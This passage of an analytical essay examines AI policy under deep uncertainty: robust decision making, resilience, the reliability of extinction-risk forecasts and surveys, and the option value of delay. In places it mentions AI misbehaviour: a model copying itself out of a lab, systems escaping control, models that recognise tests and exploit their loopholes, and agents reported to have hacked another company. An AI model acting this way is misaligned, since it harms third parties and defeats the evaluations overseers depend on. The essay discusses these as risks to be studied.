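The worry also applies to the rules for using ranges of probability. E-admissibility can allow an action that all but one of the committee's members think terrible, and maxmin expected utility ranks actions only by their most pessimistic estimates. Mogensen and Thorstad imagine two tax policies that do about equally well at the extremes, one of which does much better in between. It seems right to prefer that one, but a rule based only on the extremes could select the other.

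A rule that counts how many members find an action acceptable would avoid this. But a range contains infinitely many points, so counting them means nothing until someone decides how to weight them. Savage had already objected to putting probabilities on probabilities. If a person thinks one of several probabilities is right, and says how likely each is to be right, the weighted average is that person's own credence. With equal weights, p and q both average 10.5% in the minister's range. That gives expected values of −5 for building now, 29.6 for delay and 0 for not building, so the minister could just maximise expected value and delay.

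Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible defence, which is that the argument works only if exactly one committee member is right. Many philosophers who favour ranges of probabilities think no member is right, because when evidence is weak the correct belief is the whole range. On that view, the weights measure how much of the committee supports an action and aren't probabilities.

They aren't sure how persuasive this defence is, and they point out that it fits badly with the way the method's developers often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. The defence also can't be used when analysts count futures instead of probabilities, as they usually do, because exactly one of the futures will happen. Three operations researchers had already noted in 1972 that counting acceptable outcomes is the same as giving every outcome equal probability and valuing it at 1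 if it is acceptable and 0 if not. Equal weights are hard to justify here, and pass-or-fail scoring is a further problem because a future that misses the requirement by one unit counts the same as one that ends in extinction.

The other part of the rule, settling for good enough, needs its own justification. The economist Herbert Simon recommended it for searches. Someone selling a house may sensibly accept the first decent offer, because waiting for a better one takes time and money. But a minister who already has all the policies to choose from doesn't need to search. Choosing a merely adequate policy could then mean rejecting one that is better in every future. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that the rule could serve as a minimum standard, and the minister could use other criteria to choose among the policies that meet it.

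A better argument comes from voting theory. Suppose we treat each pair of probabilities in the minister's range as a voter who chooses the action with the highest expected value. Delay gets 71% of the votes, not building 17% and building now 12%. If officials then replace "delay" with five slightly different timetables that share its votes equally, each gets about 14%, and not building wins. Under approval voting, each voter supports every option that is good enough, so the five timetables don't take votes from one another. This is an advantage because officials can divide almost any policy into versions.

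The advantage requires a fixed standard for "good enough". The method's developers usually measure regret instead, so that a strategy won't look foolish afterwards beside the alternatives. Suppose the minister accepts any action whose expected value is within 20 of the best. Delay then passes across the whole range, while not building passes in 39% of it and building now in 33%. But adding a new option can change which actions count as good enough, just as the crash programme changed the minister's choice under minimax regret, so the case for delay is weaker than it looks.

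Mogensen and Thorstad also think a fixed standard suits catastrophes better than one based on regret. If a runaway greenhouse effect were going to make the Earth uninhabitable whatever people did, no policy would carry any regret, but the result would still be a catastrophe. Similarly, in the table with a rival that builds anyway, a regret standard would count all three actions as successes when AI is unsafe either way.

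Approval voting may not be the best voting method either. Other ways of combining votes don't require a standard of "good enough", and Mogensen and Thorstad consider this the strongest obstacle to justifying the rule, though they draw no firm conclusion. On their analysis, the method is still useful for finding weaknesses in a policy, but the minister has little reason to choose a policy based on the shares.

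### What researchers recommend for AI

Most of the advice about AI uses the method's principles without its simulations. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) recommends the approach for public policy generally. The "Great Acceleration" is the rapid growth since about 1950 in human activity and its effects on the planet. Lempert argues that relying on predictions in such a period can undermine trust and lead to bad decisions. Lempert recommends that experts use several models, expect surprises, and work out robust policies with the public and decision-makers.

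Sarma and colleagues apply similar principles in RAND's report on forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They recommend using forecasts the way military planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Government agencies could similarly write plans for AGI arriving soon and list the signs that would make them reconsider. Governments can keep investing in innovation whatever they believe about timing, but wait to adjust support for workers until they see effects on jobs.

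In March 2026, Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* explicitly recommended robust decision making. AI companies' safety policies focus on preventing accidents, and Mengesha thinks they neglect how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. For instance, a model might copy itself out of a laboratory but fail to make itself more capable, and nobody would be sure how dangerous it was.

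Mengesha proposes a public registry of such scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of power and water systems, and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do and what would prompt them to act. Officials could then find gaps and conflicts before a crisis. A company that filed a good plan might get easier access to public contracts, and one that failed to act on its plan could forfeit a bond. This resembles the step in which analysts look for the conditions that make a policy fail, but it uses written plans instead of a computer model.

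Two other RAND projects concentrate on futures that are good or at least survivable. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) reports on a June 2024 workshop where the organisers gave 12 participants two stories of people flourishing with AI in 2045 and asked how society could have got there. The organisers deliberately left existential risk aside. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes four futures between great abundance and human extinction, in which AI accidents cancel out some or all of the technology's benefits. Jackson argues that a country that copes well with accidents could overtake one that built advanced AI first.

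Robalino and Lempert ran simulations, as did Rennels and colleagues, while the works on AI review forecasts, compare institutions or tell stories about possible futures. Simulations would be harder for AI because no accepted model connects, for example, a six-month delay to the chance of losing control of a system. But analysts can run several rival models and see which assumptions matter. The earlier example of a national slowdown is a very small model of this kind, which varied only the danger of the rival's system. A fuller study could vary the other numbers too and show which ones officials most need to investigate.

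### Resilience and reducing uncertainty

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most detailed case for AI policies that suit many futures. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight Institute at Columbia University, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because businesses and public bodies change slowly, and they expect people to stay in control of it. They oppose using estimated probabilities of catastrophe to make decisions, because they think the estimates have no sound basis.

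Narayanan and Kapoor see a dilemma for governments. If a superintelligence might escape control, it makes sense to let only a few closely watched organisations build powerful AI. If the main danger is people misusing AI or using it to gain power over others, that concentration makes things worse. They doubt a compromise between the two approaches would work. They want governments to prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out wrong.

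One such policy is to reduce the uncertainty. Early in 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think research can similarly show whether the danger of AI systems turning against people is real. They recommend paying for studies of how criminals actually use AI, requiring companies to report failures, and telling researchers what evidence would help officials. When a government considers any other AI policy, it should also ask whether that policy would produce useful evidence.

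Their main recommendation is resilience, the capacity to deal with harm when it comes. They sort policies for it into four groups:

- Protecting the foundations of society, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- Building the capacity to respond, for example by hiring technical experts into government and requiring AI developers to be more open.
- Preparing for harm directly, with early-warning systems, defences against known risks and legal protection for whistleblowers.
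- Spreading AI widely, by encouraging competition, releasing models openly and having several regulators.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the policies in the first three groups "no regret" policies, meaning that they will help whatever happens with AI. They admit that spreading AI widely could make a superintelligence harder to control, but they would still do so, cautiously, while preparing to change course.

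Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in May 2026 in the Knight Institute essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. It replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify unusual measures such as stopping companies from releasing some products. They call a measure more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. A measure with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

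They also argue that restrictions would achieve little. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known. They estimate that freely available models are only months behind the best ones. If restrictions provide a few months' delay, governments should use it to strengthen defences. Hospitals, schools and power grids need help finding the weak points in their software before attackers do. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous requests, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

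They think resilience gets less attention than restrictions because it is harder to organise. It requires new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. This explains the neglect well, but it also weakens their case, because a policy that works only if a slow government becomes much more capable could fail in many futures. A proper test of resilience would include those futures.

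### Futures that leave no time to recover

Some people who reject Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI accept much of their advice. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum post, calls that view deeply wrong but says their policy conclusions may be correct, because a more dangerous technology makes it more important not to slow down defences. *Radical Optionality* sees a real possibility that within ten years AI will change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, but it also recommends building government capacity that suits a broad range of scenarios. Agreement between people with such different expectations is some evidence that these policies are robust.

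The strongest objection to relying on resilience is that it takes time to build, and some futures may leave no time for it. Mengesha writes that as potential harms grow and response times shrink, learning from accidents becomes undesirable or impossible. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some company leaders expect, much of the preparation they recommend may come too late. Nobody recovers from an existential catastrophe, so resilience can help against one only by stopping a smaller harm from growing into it.

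Suppose resilience prevents 90% of the catastrophes that develop slowly and none of those that develop quickly. It then prevents 72% of all potential catastrophes if 20% of them are quick, but only 18% if 80% are quick. The policy helps in both cases, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government should want it whoever is correct about AI. But in the second case most of the danger remains, and the government has a much stronger reason to restrict or delay AI as well. To decide whether to do so, it has to return to the dispute about how quickly catastrophes could develop.

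"No regret" is therefore a misleading name, at least if "regret" has the meaning it has in minimax regret. A government that relied on resilience alone could regret it very much in a future where only a delay would have prevented disaster.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they don't expect sudden leaps in what AI can do, and that restrictions are brittle because they fail completely once someone gets around them. The brittleness argument is persuasive for misuse, where the danger comes from capabilities that soon spread to everyone. It applies less to a system that escapes control inside the first company to build it, because that danger arises before the technology has spread. Leaving sudden leaps out of the test also makes resilience look more robust than it is. The same criticism applies to RAND's workshop and Jackson's four futures if anyone uses them to judge how well policies prevent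 extinction, which was not their purpose. Robust decision making ends with a search for counterexamples, and for AI that search has to include futures with fast progress.

Some measures, such as testing models before release, could serve both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor consider voluntary testing a relatively mild intervention that, done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. Someone who fears a fast catastrophe would want testing to begin before a company uses a new system internally, and the power to stop the project if the results were bad.

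## How much probability estimates about AI can tell a decision-maker

The dispute over the likelihood of an AI catastrophe reached the general public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the leading AI companies were gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quoted both. A summary at the top of the article changed "within the next decade" to "this decade", which shortens the forecast period by about six years.

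Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to disproof. A single probability never quite meets that standard. If people are still alive in 2036, that won't prove Hubinger wrong, because his estimate left a nearly 90% chance that they would be. Checking such an estimate requires examining the reasoning behind it or the forecaster's record on many other questions.

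### Past cases, theory and judgment

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that neither check works for existential risk from AI. They said nobody has given governments a good reason to believe any of the numbers, though they don't object in principle to putting probabilities on unique events.

Most risk estimates are based on a class of similar past cases, and Knight saw how loosely people can choose that class. In car insurance, the choice might change a motorist's estimated risk by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. The choice matters more in politics, where a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that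 caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has hit the Earth in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often larger ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain, but the comparison rests on assumptions with much less support, and it gives no information about whether people could control the system.

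That leaves the forecaster's judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". This is too dismissive of some estimates. Carlsmith's argument about scheming and the survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues give reasons that other people can examine and reject. But those reasons don't determine the numbers, because someone can agree with every step of a discussion of oversight and still not know whether to give oversight a 30% or a 70% chance of working.

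### Why a track record may not help

People often trust a doctor or a weather forecaster who can't explain every judgment, because those judgments are usually right. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why it is hard to judge forecasters of rare events by their record.

Two forecasters, F and G, each predict a long series of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probability of each event. F always states it. G states it unless it is below 1%, in which case G says 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. F is the better forecaster, and the question is how many forecasts it takes to show this.

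Two common ways of scoring forecasts are:

- The logarithmic score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability f, the score is log f if it happens and log(1 − f) if it doesn't. Higher is better.
- The Brier score. The forecaster's penalty is (1 − f)² if the event happens and f² if it doesn't. Lower is better.

G differs from F on only one event in a hundred, and only slightly on those. G's average disadvantage per forecast is about 0.000025 on the logarithmic score and 0.00000033 on the Brier score. Luck makes individual scores vary far more than that. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance at about 0.1, so an average over N forecasts typically differs from its long-run value by about √(0.1/N). That error shrinks to the size of G's disadvantage only after about 160 million forecasts on the logarithmic score and 900 billion on the Brier score, in line with Narayanan and Kapoor's estimates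 of roughly a hundred million and a trillion. They conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates very small risks.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on F and G forecasting different events. If they forecast the same events, their luck is mostly the same, and it cancels when we subtract F's score from G's. About 100,000 forecasts would then be enough with either score. If all the questions were about events with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. G's forecasts imply that ten of those thousand events will happen, but their true probabilities average 0.5%, so only about five will.

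A gross exaggeration would show even sooner. Suppose G gives a 1% chance to each of 300 events whose actual chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if 1% were correct, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would.

So the scoring rules are a smaller obstacle than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. The bigger obstacle is finding 300 events similar enough to human extinction from AI that success in forecasting them would carry over. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster who is excellent at predicting elections and then announces that aliens will land within a year. The election record would not persuade anyone to believe the announcement. Their argument about skill therefore depends on the lack of a reference class.

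The thought experiment also matters less for larger estimates. With a floor of 10% instead of 1%, the paper's formula gives about 10,000 forecasts on the logarithmic score. If anyone could devise a good test, it could distinguish people who put the risk from AI at one in a thousand from people who put it at one in ten, because their estimates are far enough apart.

### The 2022 tournament

In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, made the most thorough attempt to improve such estimates. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months giving probabilities for various disasters and trying to persuade one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most superforecasters earned the name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting contest sponsored by an American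 intelligence research agency. In later tests, they kept their lead for several years, mainly on geopolitical questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor give these estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| | A quarter of forecasts were at or below | Median | A quarter were at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

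The experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. Estimates near the top of the experts' range were at least 100 times those near the bottom of the superforecasters' range.

The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to award the prizes, so they rewarded participants partly for predicting what the other forecasters would say. This method worked well in a study of Covid-19 policies. It relies on the idea that the easiest way to predict careful people's answers is to work out the right answer. When there is little evidence, people may do better by guessing the conventional figure. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the published medians will become that figure in later rounds.

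The organisers also paid people for persuading others, yet they reported that few minds changed, even among the most active participants. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to general outlooks on the world, well beyond AI. This is probably the most damaging result for anyone hoping to settle the matter by asking better forecasters. If the gap came from one side not knowing what the other knows, months of argument between capable people ought to have narrowed it.

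Narayanan and Kapoor trust the superforecasters more than the AI experts, because specialists have done worse than trained forecasters in earlier research. But they think both groups' estimates may be far too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting as a hobby. These are plausible reasons for a bias, but they don't show how large it is. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Such researchers could expect either more danger or more benefit.

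Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic score inflates estimates, because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens. They say an unsure forecaster will play safe by choosing a number near the top of their range. As they explain more accurately in a footnote, the score rewards people for reporting the average of their range. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 9.9% should say 5%. They would also need that figure to calculate an expected value, so reporting it doesn't exaggerate the risk.

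### Forecasts that people can already check

Forecasts about the near future can soon be checked against what happened. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a group's predictions of how AI systems would score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, related to AI research, and found that the median forecasts were mostly accurate. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

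Three quarters of the forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, and half expected such AI by 2030. Their success shows that people who think the risk is high can predict AI progress sensibly and aren't simply carried away by enthusiasm for the technology. It doesn't show that worried people predict better than others, which would take a comparison with less worried forecasters who answered the same questions.

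Researchers who publish on AI have tended to predict slower progress than they later thought likely. In a 2016 survey, their median date for a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, the median was 2047 in 2023 and 2042 at the end of 2024. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023. Nobody yet knows which date is closest, but a group that keeps revising its forecasts in one direction was probably too slow to take account of the evidence.

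A good record of forecasting benchmarks tests beliefs about how fast AI will improve, but even perfect benchmark forecasts would leave much of the dispute unresolved, at least for the economy. Karger and Kuusela (2026) asked economists and others to forecast AI's economic effects and found that their disagreements came less from differing views about the pace of AI progress than from differing views about what highly capable AI would do to the economy.

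Some newer questions address the disputed part more directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts predicted that losses from cybercrime by 2031 would be about 52% higher if AI advanced quickly than if it advanced slowly. The median expert also gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if progress was rapid. Without that assumption, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same. People will be able to check these forecasts for whichever pace occurs. But the forecasts won't directly show what a government would gain by slowing AI down, because a world with rapid progress may differ from a slower one in other ways.

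### Surveys on good and bad outcomes

A minister who wants to know whether building advanced AI would do more good than harm needs estimates of both the benefits and the dangers. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked AI researchers about both since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, which had a response rate of 21%. The median probabilities for the long-run effect of human-level AI were 20% for extremely good, 25% for good, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad and 5% for extremely bad. These medians add up to only 80% because the middle answer for one outcome can come from a different person than the middle answer for another.

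Whether these favourable-looking answers imply a positive expected value depends on how much each outcome is worth. Suppose someone's credences are these answers scaled to add up to 100%, and they value an extremely good outcome at 100, a good one at 50, a neutral one at 0 and a bad one at −50. If an extremely bad outcome is worth −400, as in the three-option table, the expected value is about 9. If it is worth −1,000, the expected value is about −28. The expected value becomes negative when an extremely bad outcome is worth less than −550.

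AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* covered 2,778 researchers. Sixty-eight per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of this group gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. So most respondents weren't confident of either extreme, and believing that good outcomes were more likely than bad gave them little basis for judging whether a gamble was worth taking.

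AI Impacts published the next round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, using answers the researchers gave in December 2024. According to Portfolio, the median estimate for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

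AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. If everyone who didn't reply put the risk below 10%, the share of researchers putting it at 10% or more would fall from about half to one in twenty. That assumption is extreme, but the survey alone can't rule it out. After the 2016 survey, the survey team compared respondents with people who hadn't replied and found only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and country. This makes a severe bias less likely but doesn't show that the two groups hold the same opinions. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably also underrepresented, because their employers now publish less.

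Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with the researchers' 5%. The question was worded slightly differently and asked more than two years later, but much of the gap probably reflects who chooses to attend such an event.

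Question wording affects estimates of dates the most. When AI Impacts asked when people could automate every occupation, instead of when machines would do every task better and more cheaply, the median answer moved from 2042 to 2098. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey's methods. The estimates of extreme risk look steadier, with medians of 5% or 10% depending on the wording in the 2023 survey, but a government might act quite differently on those two figures.

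A median can also make researchers look more united than they are. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of answers to the 2023 question ran from 0% to 70%, and that the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median. Kauk then put the same question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of their answers ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, including published polls. An official who asked several chatbots would get about the same number each time and could easily mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

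### What numbers are good for

One argument for these forecasts is that words are vaguer than numbers, though defenders don't usually claim that the numbers are precise. Two officials can agree that a risk is "negligible" while their estimates of its probability differ by a factor of a hundred. Alexander also complained that Cowen's "distant possibility" was vague.

Numbers can also help people find out what they disagree about. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% and a worried colleague puts it at 10%. The sceptic sees a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction estimate to 5% if it happened. The colleague sees an 80% chance of such an attack and would move only to 10.2%, having largely expected it. They now know that this event would bring their estimates much closer together, and a government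 can watch for it.

Changes in a forecast can be informative even when its exact level isn't. In December 2021 users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. The figure rose to 45% in late January and to 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still writing that Russia wouldn't invade. The invasion began on 24 February. The forecasters did well on this one question, but troop movements gave them fresh evidence every week, and the answer came within three months. For similar reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting of AI milestones and economic effects.

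Narayanan and Kapoor don't think numbers solve the problem of vague words either. Lina Khan, then chair of America's Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the risk of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say that figure is about a thousand times too high for an optimist. Their remark implies that an optimist's estimate should be no higher than roughly 0.015%, which suggests how hard it is to discuss the subject without some number in mind.

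A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a more serious difficulty, which is that uncertainty also applies to the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they call unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. But the claim that restrictions would likely increase the risk is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, and no reference class or established theory supports it. The reader agreed that policies should help on balance even if the risk is negligible, but asked why they shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

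Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom, so they examine why estimates might be too high but not why they might be too low. The principle may be politically sound, but it only settles who has to make the case for a law. Someone who accepts it can conclude that nobody has justified a restriction, but would need other evidence to conclude that the risk is low.

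### Ranking dangers and crossing thresholds

Governments can sometimes use poor estimates to compare dangers, because a comparison may hold despite large errors. The superforecasters' median estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 is about 0.005% a year. With 8.3 billion people alive, that is an average of some 400,000 deaths a year. A 10% chance, over five years, of a disaster that kills a million people averages 20,000 deaths a year. The extinction estimate could be nearly 20 times too high and extinction would still be the larger danger. If the estimate were 100 times too high, the comparison would reverse, and the tournament's forecasts differed by at least that factor.

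*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, for example one that kills over a million people or costs over $100 billion. Assuming governments and companies took practical precautions, only five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. An official can use these results to see where ordinary precautions might not be enough. They are less useful for ranking the dangers by severity, since a costly cyberattack and a million deaths both count as catastrophes.

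Researchers rank the risks in yet another order when asked how concerned they are. In the survey that Portfolio describes, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. These results don't contradict a median estimate of 10% for extinction or loss of power, since a risk that few people name as their main concern can still be likely enough to justify precautions.

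The estimates are harder to use for deciding whether a risk has crossed a particular threshold. If preparation could remove all of the danger in the three-option table, building now would be better than delay only when the risk was below 4%. The tournament medians of 0.38% and 3% are below that threshold, and the survey medians of 5% and 10% are above it. If preparation could remove none of the danger, building now would be better than delay at all four figures. Forecasters weren't asked how much of the danger preparation would remove, so even exact estimates of the risk wouldn't settle the choice.

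Estimates for AI also include the forecaster's guess about how companies and governments will respond, much as the total from the survival stories included the chance of a ban. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that this guess is hard to separate from the danger itself, because developers try to make systems controllable anyway so they can sell them.

The estimates are more helpful when the threshold for acting lies well outside the range of disagreement. Suppose a testing programme lowers every result by 0.5 on the table's scale but prevents half of all catastrophes, each of which turns a result of 100 into −400. The programme is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.2%. The median estimates from both tournament groups and the surveys all exceed this, so a minister could approve the programme without deciding which group to believe. Someone who trusts none of them could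 still object, but would need to explain why the risk is lower than even the superforecasters thought.

### Whether an estimate can justify coercive law

A company can risk its own money on a hunch about AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor hold governments to a stricter standard because laws restrict people's choices. They think a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would hurt the people and companies who benefit from open models. An expert estimate of 10% would be a poor justification for the ban unless the experts could explain how they reached it.

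This part of their argument is persuasive, and the surveys support it. AI Impacts asked researchers what global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Thirty-four per cent chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. The researchers' median estimate was 10%, but they didn't agree that it called for a slowdown, so a government can't present a slowdown as the experts' verdict. They agreed more about safety research, which 72% thought should have a higher priority.

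Laws seldom need to rest on a probability of extinction alone. In the summer of 2026, some 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company. The L.A. Times cites the attack to explain how systems can do illegal things in pursuit of their goals. A government could require companies to test and contain such agents because of that attack, and it could explain the rule to someone who thinks extinction is impossible. Estimates of extinction risk might then influence how urgently officials write the rule or how much they spend enforcing it.

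A ban on building more capable systems would take away much more, and past accidents with weaker systems don't establish that accidents with more capable ones would be catastrophic. Supporters of a ban would have to explain how the catastrophe would happen and why a less restrictive law wouldn't prevent it. It would be unreasonable to require them to prove that it will happen, because the proof might come too late. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that difficulty at the start of their essay, but their standard doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough.

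## Whether delay is possible and what it would teach

A government may want to wait for more evidence about AI if the evidence it has is worrying but too weak to justify a ban. Waiting helps only if the government learns something in the meantime and can still act on it. In the 1970s, economists worked out how to value this kind of delay, mostly for decisions about land.

### The value of keeping a choice open

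Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the idea in 1974, as did Claude Henry independently. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), Henry considered whether to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. Planners often replace each uncertain quantity with its expected value and compare the totals. Henry proved that this leads them to choose the irreversible action too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

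A forest example in the OECD's *Quasi-option value* shows why. A government can clear a forest for farming now, or keep it and decide later, but it can't restore a forest it has cleared. Nobody yet knows whether the forest contains valuable genetic information. Keeping the forest for good is worth 320 if it contains such information and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140. Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely and clearing the forest at once is worth 200.

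An analyst who compares only the permanent choices will recommend clearing, because keeping the forest for good is worth only (320 + 60)/2 = 190. But a government that waits can keep the forest if it turns out to be valuable and clear it if not, so waiting is worth (320 + 140)/2 = 230. The difference of 40 is the option value of waiting, which the analyst has missed.

In general, let a and b be the uncertain values of two actions that will be available later, and let E stand for expected value. Then

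option value = E[max(a, b)] − max(E[a], E[b]).

The first term is the value of choosing after the uncertainty is resolved, and the second is the value of choosing before then. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the difference is never negative. It is zero if waiting teaches nothing, or if nothing learned by waiting would change the choice.

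An irreversible action can still be worth taking after option value is counted. If clearing the forest at once were worth 240, the government should clear it. Arrow and Fisher themselves said that irreversibility reduces an action's benefits, and that people should then weigh the reduced benefits against the costs as usual. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) quote this passage in *Quasi-Option Value* to answer a critic.

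The size of the effect varies a lot. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how much the forests benefit other countries. In a small survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, respondents valued a year's learning at more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

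### Adding a safety test to the three-option table

Suppose the probability of "unsafe either way" (q) is 20%. Delay is then worth −16, not building is worth 0, and building now is worth at most 0. A minister who compares the three rows once has no reason to delay.

Now suppose that the delay gives researchers time to develop a safety test. It catches 80% of unsafe systems but, unlike the test considered earlier, also stops 10% of safe ones. If a system fails, the developers stop for good, which is worth 0. There are three possible results:

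- AI is safe after preparation and passes the test. This has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% and is worth 80, so it adds 57.6.
- AI is unsafe and the test misses it. This has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% and is worth −400, so it subtracts 16.
- The system fails the test, rightly or wrongly, and the developers stop. This has a probability of 24% and adds nothing.

Delay is now worth 41.6. The minister's best choice without the test was worth 0, so the option value of waiting is also 41.6.

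The test doesn't have to be very good for delay to beat not building. If it catches a share c of unsafe systems and wrongly stops a share f of safe ones, delay is worth 64(1 − f) − 80(1 − c). If f is 10%, delay beats not building when the test catches more than 28% of unsafe systems. If f is 50%, the test has to catch more than 60%. A test that stops safe and unsafe systems equally often never makes delay better than not building, because its results carry no information.

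These results assume, among other things, that somebody knows roughly how good the test is. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. If three quarters of unsafe systems recognised the test and behaved well in it, the test would catch at most 25% of unsafe systems, and delay would be worth no more than −2.4.

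Another assumption is that developers can run the test safely. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked into another company during an evaluation of their hacking skills, as the testing organisation METR described in its investigation the following month. Testing for some dangers may also require building much of the risky system first.

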